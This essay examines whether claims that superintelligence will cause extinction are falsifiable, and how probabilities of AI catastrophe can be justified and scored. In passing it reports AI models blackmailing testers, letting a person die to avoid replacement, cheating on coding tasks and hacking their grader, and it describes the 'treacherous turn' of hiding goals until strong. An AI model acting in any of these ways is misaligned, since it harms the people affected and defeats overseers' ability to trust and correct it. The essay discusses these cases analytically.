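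Human survival after superintelligence is built would falsify the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Andreessen's question about how we would know that danger is close is harder to answer. It is also more important, because a good answer would let people stop in time. His remarks about cults and salaries have no bearing on whether the belief that AI is dangerous is true. His own essay also fails his test in places. For example, he states flatly that AI will not come to life and kill us, but doesn't say what would change his mind before it did. His forecast that AI will not cause mass unemployment is easier to test, because employment statistics could show it to be wrong.

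Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the charge more briefly in September 2026. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that scientific claims need falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", and that people must be able to prove or disprove them. Popper required only that a disproof be possible, because he thought that no number of observations could prove a general theory.

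Khlaaf also makes a more concrete objection, which shows that parts of the danger argument are testable. She points out that operators keep nuclear facilities disconnected from the public internet, so Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to get in on a USB drive. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) cites a RAND report that found strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that it might do so if armed forces made it part of the chain of decisions. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the biological route. He says making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions, and the whole thing collapses if one piece goes in at the wrong time or temperature.

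These objections could all be correct without refuting the general claim. Soares told the same Scripps News reporter that the worry is about AI that "does not need to take our nukes" because it could start from almost nothing and develop its own weapons or something better. Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving". He says it may be enough for a debate, but legislators need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Coxon, whose resignation started that month's alarm, admitted that specific scenarios were "very difficult to convey".

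Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, describes a catch-22 in Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*: only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do. He compares asking people to predict it to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. Walsh ranks five scenarios from vaguest to most precise and thinks they become more probable in that order. This can be right if the vaguest scenario means a method that nobody has thought of, but not if it means any method at all, because adding detail to a story can only make it less likely. Popper noticed that the less a claim says, the harder it is to refute.

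Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the fullest version of the charge. They accept that nobody can be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they expect a theory of how deep learning shapes goals to make predictions about existing systems. They argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable", however detailed it is.

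They then look at how Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence from present systems. The book's online supplement lists six kinds of incident as signs of "alien drives", including models that blackmailed people in tests or chose to let a person die to avoid replacement, a model that cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the evidence fits "human drives" better. But when a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares call that weak evidence of its real goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. This means they count bad behaviour as support for their theory without counting good behaviour against it.

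Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. It would be silly to believe this without specific evidence, they argue, even though one could say that most possible motives for sharing food are not generous. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly, and afterwards maintained that their theory had always allowed for it. They call the method closer to theology than to science.

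The accusation is in tension with another of Barnett and colleagues' claims, that "Y&S's theory would most naturally predict" people catching AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict such plots in today's systems, it is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. If it predicts nothing about today's systems, their friendliness is not evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the theory used to make this prediction and that its defenders have since dropped it. That would be a fair criticism, but it is about how people have treated the theory over time, and it needs evidence of what they said and when.

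### Replies to the charge

An untestable claim may still be true. If untestability were evidence against a claim, it would count equally against the claim's denial, and the two cannot both be improbable. But untestability does remove one way of becoming confident in a claim. Someone can reasonably argue, for reasons nobody can yet check, that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but anyone who says that it almost certainly would, and cannot name an observation that would lower that probability, needs a very strong argument on other grounds.

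A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues thinks the case should rest on logic rather than empirical evidence, because the feared behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, or may be easy to correct until then. The commenter argues that if a person can already think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a superhuman system might do the same. This is a reason to take deception seriously, but it doesn't show how likely deception is. A valid argument is only as certain as its premises, and the premises about what training does to a network are empirical.

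The same commenter complains, more convincingly, that critics reject the evidence when they get it. When researchers set up a situation in which a model schemes against its developers, critics often object that the set-up was artificial. That objection may be right about a particular experiment, but a critic who would raise it against every possible experiment also has an unfalsifiable theory.

S.K., in a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to the essay, disputes that all the models' misconduct resembles human vices. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit, which is not a familiar human vice. S.K. adds that no existing model could live independently of people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying, and its good conduct is weak evidence of safety. Even if models had human drives, S.K. argues, that would be little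 reassurance, since such drives did not stop Germans from supporting the Nazis.

The alternative that Barnett and colleagues prefer, "human drives", is also hard to falsify. People share cookies, cheat in exams and commit genocide, so "human drives" fits nearly any behaviour at least as easily as "alien drives" does. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that AI will want strange things is almost as hard to test. The obsession with spirals is strange, but nobody deduced it from the theory beforehand.

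### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for detailed predictions by distinguishing "easy calls" from "hard calls". Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. In the same way, they argue, people can foresee how a conflict with a superintelligence would end without knowing its goals, its weapons or the date. *seek fair expectations of others models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly compares demanding short-term predictions from a long-term theory to expecting climate scientists to forecast the weather.

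The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that extinction is an easy call. Confidence about the ice cube, like an amateur's certainty of losing to Stockfish, comes from long experience. Climate scientists have also been able to test their theory decades before its long-term forecasts could be checked. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, a NASA group led by James Hansen predicted that the dust would cool the planet by about half a degree Celsius by late 1992, and temperatures fell by roughly that much.

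Ice melts in hot water because, at that temperature, its molecules have vastly more ways to be liquid than solid, and nothing guides them back into a crystal. Yudkowsky and Soares think, similarly, that very few of the goals a mature AI could have are good for humans, so it will almost certainly end up with others. But developers do try to guide the system towards the few good ones, and water in a freezer predictably turns to ice. The danger argument seems to need training to resemble the hot water rather than the freezer. Since that is in dispute, calling the outcome easy to predict assumes an answer to the dispute.

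### Rescuing a theory from an awkward observation

A single observation seldom refutes even a falsifiable theory. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own, because scientists need other assumptions to predict the result. If the prediction fails, they can deduce that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general.

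In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and instead dropped the assumption that there were no more planets, then calculated where another one would have to be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also didn't match the theory's predictions, but nobody found the planet he proposed. General relativity eventually explained the discrepancy.

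Arguments about superintelligence need many such extra assumptions, and people often leave them unsaid. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort its premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causes and values. Across all topics, 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk. When the models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, mostly because the speakers disagreed about causes or the future.

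The podcast guests rarely disagreed about the present. LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, but the finding helps to explain why new facts resolve so little of the disagreement. A fact about today's models is evidence about superintelligence only when combined with a causal premise linking the two, and the two sides use different premises.

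The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who tried to improve on Popper, offered a way to tell good rescues of a theory from bad ones. He expected scientists to protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it. He called the work "progressive" if the changes led to new predictions and some of them came true, as with Neptune, and "degenerating" if the changes only explained what people already knew. One of his examples of degenerating work was Marxism, whose followers had expected revolution in the most industrialised countries and explained only afterwards why it had come in Russia.

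Barnett and colleagues complain of a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact", which is very nearly Lakatos's definition of a degenerating programme. Whether the theory fits that definition depends on how a defender explains the good behaviour of present systems. Lakatos's standard also applies to optimists' explanations of bad behaviour.

| Explanation | What it predicts before anyone builds a superintelligence |
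|---|---|
| Models behave well because they are too weak to gain from rebelling | Serious misconduct grows as models gain ability and opportunity |
| Models behave well because they are hiding their goals | Models act differently when they believe nobody is watching |
| Hostile goals appear only once a takeover would succeed | Nothing |
| The misconduct was a fault, and developers have fixed it | The same fault becomes rarer in later models |
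| The misconduct was human, not alien | Very little, because people do almost everything |

Barnett and colleagues are therefore right about the version of the danger argument in which nothing that happens before a takeover could count against it, but wrong if they mean every version. The accusation that the theory was reinterpreted afterwards is also partly unfair, because Bostrom described a "treacherous turn" in 2014, before modern chatbots existed. In this scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. The idea still has the drawback that an honest system and a treacherous one would look alike until the turn.

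El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, shows that critics can treat the argument that superintelligence endangers humanity as testable. He divides it into an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, and checks each part against the record from 2023 to 2025. He also says Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster within a decade. Their book's title gives no such deadline, though one would make the claim easier to test. Because his check ends in 2025, it cannot settle much about systems that became far more capable in 2026, but his method is better than declaring the whole subject unscientific.

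Events in 2026 have done little to decide between the two theories. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that was grading them, Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters could say that training had produced goals nobody intended. But in 2025 Barnett and colleagues had listed reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, among the most plausible future risks, so their side can claim the incident too.

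Lakatos's standard also takes time to apply. He warned against dropping a research programme as soon as it starts to degenerate, because it may recover, and thought people could judge it properly only in hindsight. Governments would have to decide whether to allow a superintelligence before they had that hindsight.

### What survivors can learn from survival

Nobody could have survived to see a warning of the end of the world come true, so the failure of every earlier warning should reassure people less than it often does. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the way people come to have evidence limits what the evidence can be. Similarly, a fisherman whose net has a two-inch mesh will catch no fish smaller than two inches, however many are in the lake.

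Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this effect makes history look safer than it was, and called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow". Suppose half of all inhabited planets suffer a certain disaster, which kills everyone on 90% of the planets it strikes. Of 100 planets, 50 escape the disaster and 5 survive it with some inhabitants left. Only 5 of the 55 planets that are still inhabited have the disaster in their past, so a historian who visited them would estimate the risk at about 9% instead of 50%.

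In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this inference. The disagreement is over whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Suppose someone finds no disaster in their planet's past and doesn't know whether the risk was 50%, as above, or 1%. With a 50% risk, 50 planets in 100 have inhabitants and an undamaged past. With a 1% risk, 99 do. If this person treats their existence as evidence, they count all 100 planets, and the observation is useful because it is about twice as likely if the risk is low. But if they take the existence of observers for granted, they count only the planets that still have them. The undamaged share is then 91% if the risk is high and 99.9% if it is low, so the observation hardly helps them tell which is right.

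A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie suggests that survivors may treat their own survival as evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. It seems much more sensible for the prisoner to suspect that they meant to miss than to say that there is nothing to explain because only a living prisoner can wonder about it. Elliott Sober, another philosopher, once argued that the prisoner could not draw this conclusion, though a bystander could.

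Superintelligence is more like the prisoner's case than the historian's, because people will be alive beforehand and can write down what they expect. Someone might give equal credence to two theories, one with a 90% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone in its first year and one with a 10% chance. If that person is still alive after the year, counting survival as evidence lowers their credence in the more dangerous theory from 50% to 10%. Ignoring it leaves the figure at 50%, which would be an odd response to seeing how a prediction turned out. The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence doesn't affect the unqualified claim that everyone dies, because a single survivor would refute it.

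Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about superintelligence mainly because nobody has built one, not because of selection effects. S.K.'s point about today's models applies even more to older ones. A chatbot from 2023 could not have killed everyone, whatever its goals, so humanity was equally likely to survive it under every theory. Selection effects would not hide a smaller disaster, such as an AI system killing a million people, because billions of others would survive to observe it. If a theory implies that such disasters should come before extinction, their absence is ordinary evidence against it.

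## What a probability of extinction rests on and how it can be scored

A weather service's 20% chance of rain comes from a tested model, and a surgeon's 20% chance of complications comes from a count of earlier patients. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that the public hears an AI researcher's 20% chance of extinction in the same way, although the researcher may mean only that extinction seems unlikely but far from impossible. A financial adviser who told a client that their savings had a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admitted to having guessed, would have misled the client even if the guess was sincere.

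In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting past cases, by deducing it from a theory, or by asking people to trust the forecaster's judgment. They conclude that none of these works for extinction by AI, so the estimates are too unreliable for governments to use. In October 2026 they reissued the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, because the estimates had gained influence without becoming more rigorous. They added that they approve of numerical forecasts in general and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

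Their standard is partly political. Unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, a government that restricts what people may do with AI should be able to explain why to the people burdened by the restrictions.

### Past cases

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues against p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. The essay uses Graunt's figure as its model of an accountable estimate because anyone could check it against the same records or the next year's. Insurers still estimate a driver's risk this way, from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class.

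Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of how well past events support a forecast. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to forecast. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

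The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. No new technology has killed everyone, so treating superintelligence as another technology gives a very low probability of extinction. Treating it as a more capable species gives a much higher one, because humans have wiped out many animal species.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that this difficulty affects every theory of probability that gives people real guidance, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. Cosmos Institute takes this as an argument against p(doom), but insurers face the same difficulty. A young driver with an old van in a quiet town belongs to several classes with different accident rates, and the insurer has to choose among them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that insurance and p(doom) differ only in degree here.

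The insurer can find out that it picked the wrong class, because next year's claims will not match the premiums, but the forecaster of extinction has no such check. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly concludes, on statistical grounds, that making predictions about many individuals at once helps to reduce the problem, but that statistical tools cannot solve it for a single case.

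Governments face other dangers with hardly any past cases. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of nuclear war, since nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. The nuclear policy expert James Acton compares forecasting their use today to predicting a modern American presidential election from the results of elections before 1804. Acton still recommends trying, because it makes people consider how a particular event, such as a Ukrainian move to retake Crimea, would change the odds. This is a good reason to make forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

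### A theory to deduce from

Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, although that has never happened either. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they know how impacts become rarer as the energy rises. Suppose, in round numbers, that a one-megaton impact happens once a century and that impacts are ten times rarer for every tenfold increase in energy. A million-megaton impact would then happen about once in 100 million years, or a chance of one in a million in the next century. Scientists also need to know how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, they can use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

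The method works because large impacts obey the same physics as small ones. Nobody has a comparable law connecting the failures of present AI systems with the loss of control over a superintelligence. Some researchers have tried to deduce when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but they must guess how much computation a brain performs. Even a correct answer would not establish whether people could control AGI. The probability of every step in Carlsmith's six-step calculation is also a judgment, although the calculation resembles a deduction.

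A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Scientists can calculate the danger from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, then estimate how much a deflection programme would help. AI risk has no such baseline, because it exists only if people build AI, and the companies that build it also try to make it controllable so that customers will want it.

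### Personal judgment

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation about what a superintelligent AI might do, but no quantitative models.

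Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find that even on the narrower question of whether AI will transform society, experts disagree mainly about history and how technology develops, rather than about technical facts. They quote Hinton, who attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That principle cannot show whether the estimates are too high or too low, though it may be a sound one for making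 laws.

They also argue that unsure forecasters will give a figure near the top of their range, because some scoring rules penalise them heavily for calling an event nearly impossible if it then happens. But a high figure can be honest. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should give the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one.

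The Irish Times contrasts the superforecasters' 0.38% with the view of nine other forecasters, who saw a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), says predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But part of this gap exists because the second question covers an extra century and doesn't require that everyone die. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which she could not judge if nobody had any relevant knowledge.

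*Written in the Stars* (The Last Word on Nothing, 2026) reports Véliz's argument that there are no facts about the future because it doesn't exist yet, and that people who call their vision of it inevitable are trying to control others. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story from Véliz's book. After an astrologer correctly predicted a death at court, Louis XI of France resolved to execute him, but first asked him to predict the date of his own death. The astrologer saved his life by replying that he would die three days before the king. Véliz worries that forecasts of doom similarly frighten people today into giving more power to anyone who promises safety. This is a good reason to be careful about publicising such forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Nor does the lack of facts about the future rule out accurate forecasting, since meteorologists predict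 rain quite well.

### Acting on an unreliable number

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. Like Kent, he thinks a number is clearer than "unlikely", and he adds that it need not show how much the speaker knows, because listeners can ask. He also argues that people know something about the chance of extinction by AI. Most technologies don't destroy the world, which suggests a low figure, but he considers AI more dangerous than a trivial invention, which suggests a higher one.

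Numbers also make contradictions easier to find. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures cannot all be right, which would be hard to notice if the sceptic had said only "negligible" and "more concerned". A 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the current estimate, which is ten times the sceptic's total.

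Cosmos Institute objects that people treat p(doom) as a rough impression when anyone questions it and as a serious input when they calculate what to spend. But a rough number can be useful in a calculation if every plausible value gives the same answer. In a comment quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus, a researcher who models AI risk recommends starting with the decision and working out how high the risk would have to be to change it.

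If delaying superintelligence by one year would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and a superintelligence would have prevented all of the roughly 62 million deaths in that year, then the delay saves more lives than it loses when the risk is above about 7.5%, counting only people alive today. On these assumptions, the delay is worthwhile for someone who puts the risk at 20% but not for someone who puts it at 0.12%.

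A testing programme that costs $10 billion and also removes a tenth of the risk would save about a million lives on average, even if the probability of extinction were only 0.12%. That is about $10,000 per life, and rich countries spend far more than that to save a life on the roads. One reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thinks that estimates of 2% and 17% call for very similar policies. In these examples, they do for testing but not for the delay.

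Governments cannot avoid such judgments by refusing to state a number. If a government accepts the assumptions above and rejects the delay, it acts as though the risk were below 7.5%. Cosmos Institute replies that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They fund several approaches, prefer measures that they can easily reverse, and wait for results before spending more. This is sensible, but how much they spend still depends on whether officials consider a pandemic a serious danger or a remote one.

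Narayanan and Kapoor warn that multiplying probabilities by enormous stakes can turn into Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward justifies belief in God. That happens here only if people count the vast number who might live in the future, because then the stakes outweigh any probability, however small. If they count only people alive today, the average number of lives saved shrinks along with the probability. If the risk were one in a billion, the testing programme would save less than one life on average, and nobody would pay for it.

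The assumption that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk is also a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If they are right, a higher estimate of the risk would be a reason not to restrict it. One of their readers asked how they could be confident about this if forecasts are so unreliable. They can fairly demand strong evidence for costly restrictions, but their own claim about the effect of restrictions needs evidence too.

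### The Brier and logarithmic scores

People might still trust a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate but has usually been right before. To compare forecasters' records, they need a way to score probabilities.

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 20% chance scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the day is dry and 0.8² = 0.64 if it rains.

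This score rewards honesty. Suppose someone believes that the chance is *p* but reports *q*. The score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 20% therefore expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 20%, 0.20 from reporting 0% and 0.25 from reporting 50%. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, the best strategy would be to exaggerate, because the same person would expect 0.32 from reporting 20% and 0.20 from reporting 0%.

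Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if only an honest forecast gives the best expected score. One such rule is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Reversing the sign turns it into a penalty. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

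The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a confident forecaster is wrong. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and is infinite for someone who gave a probability of zero to an event that happened. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares that person to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

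Even a proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters care about the score itself. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, was leading his department's World Cup forecasting contest with a few matches left when he switched to more cautious probabilities than he believed, to be sure of winning. Players who are behind have the opposite incentive, to gamble on extreme forecasts. No one can wait to see whether humanity goes extinct and then award a prize, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this may pull future forecasts towards figures already published, whether or not those are accurate.

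### A worked example

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups to explore their disagreement. Their median estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%. The table shows how a forecaster with each estimate would score.

| | Forecast of 0.12% | Forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if there is no catastrophe | 0.0000014 | 0.04 |
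| Brier score if there is a catastrophe | 0.998 | 0.64 |
| Logarithmic penalty if there is no catastrophe | 0.0012 | 0.22 |
| Logarithmic penalty if there is a catastrophe | 6.73 | 1.61 |

If 2100 passes without a catastrophe, the second forecaster's Brier score will be almost 28,000 times as large as the first's. This looks like a crushing defeat, but the second forecaster also thought that the century would probably pass safely. The first gave that outcome a probability of 0.9988 and the second gave it 0.80, so it favours the first by a ratio of only

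0.9988 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.25.

Someone who began by thinking the two forecasters equally likely to be right should end up about 56% confident in the first. The logarithmic score reflects this evidence better, because the difference between the two penalties, 0.22, is the natural logarithm of 1.25. A catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by 0.20 ÷ 0.0012, or about 167 to 1, but people could use that evidence only if some of them survived.

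A single year without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence. If each forecaster spreads the risk evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the second puts the chance of a catastrophe in any given year at about 0.3%. A year without one favours the first forecaster by a ratio of 1.003 and raises an observer's confidence in that forecaster from 50% to 50.07%. Ten such years would raise it to about 50.7%.

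Each year that passes safely is stronger evidence against a forecast if the forecaster expects the danger soon. Suppose the second forecaster places half of the 20% before the end of 2030. Reaching 2031 safely would then favour the first forecaster by a factor of about 1.11. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly half the evidence that surviving the whole century would provide. If the second forecaster expects no superintelligence before 2050, surviving until then is no evidence against the forecast.

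Finance has a similar problem, because extreme losses are rare even though analysts have many days of data. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that how much a comparison of forecasts can reveal depends on the number of extreme losses, not the number of days. When extreme losses are scarce, a standard statistical test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, whichever is better. Coelho compared risk models on seven stock indices over periods of 250 days. Of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one. AI has not yet caused an existential catastrophe, so the forecaster who gives the lower probability will always score better until one happens.

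### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated and yet no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. That forecaster's average Brier score is 0.21. A better one might correctly give half the days a 60% chance and the other half none, for a score of 0.12. MacKay calls this ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones "resolution".

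Nobody can judge calibration from one forecast, because either outcome is consistent with any probability other than 0% or 100%. Ten forecasts are often too few. If a perfectly calibrated person gives ten independent events a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens. If the probabilities are 0.12% instead, it takes about 2,500 forecasts for the chance of seeing no events to fall to 5%.

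An overall score can also hide how well someone predicts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test in which half the questions are as uncertain as coin tosses and half concern events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the other questions gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but does moderately well on the other questions gets a better score, about 0.1. The paper recommends reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

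Narayanan and Kapoor go further and claim that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the unrestricted forecaster to be 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion for the Brier score.

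These numbers are so large mainly because luck on different questions hides the small difference in skill. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would help tell the forecasters apart, because they give identical answers whenever the true chance is above 1%. A worse habit, such as giving a 1% chance to events that are really one in a million, would show up in fewer questions. Across 300 such independent events, almost certainly none would happen, but if the 1% forecasts were calibrated, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none.

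People can therefore detect exaggerated fears in a field with hundreds of separate rare events, but extinction by AI is a single event. Tetlock is part of a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that addresses this by having AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Harford reports that these systems give less than a 0.5% chance that AI will kill around a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. The forecasts of smaller disasters can be scored against what happens. But a trading program losing a billion pounds differs in kind from an AI takeover, whereas small and large asteroid impacts differ mainly in size. A forecaster could therefore be well calibrated about such accidents and badly wrong about superintelligence.

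## How past forecasts about AI have turned out

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century was also too early. In the 2020s forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would improve.

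### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful recent forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers to humanity took part. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The table gives the final median forecasts for AI. The expert medians come from about 30 AI specialists.

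| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain ("extinction") | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain ("extinction") | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

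The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Their estimate for 2030 is 200 times as high, though both numbers are tiny. The groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both gave the largest share to AI.

On long-range questions, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, and those who did this best were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. If people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting the world, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, which could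 be because they are a small social group and often discuss forecasts together. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

### The tournament's first results

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups underestimated AI. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. A fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

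| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
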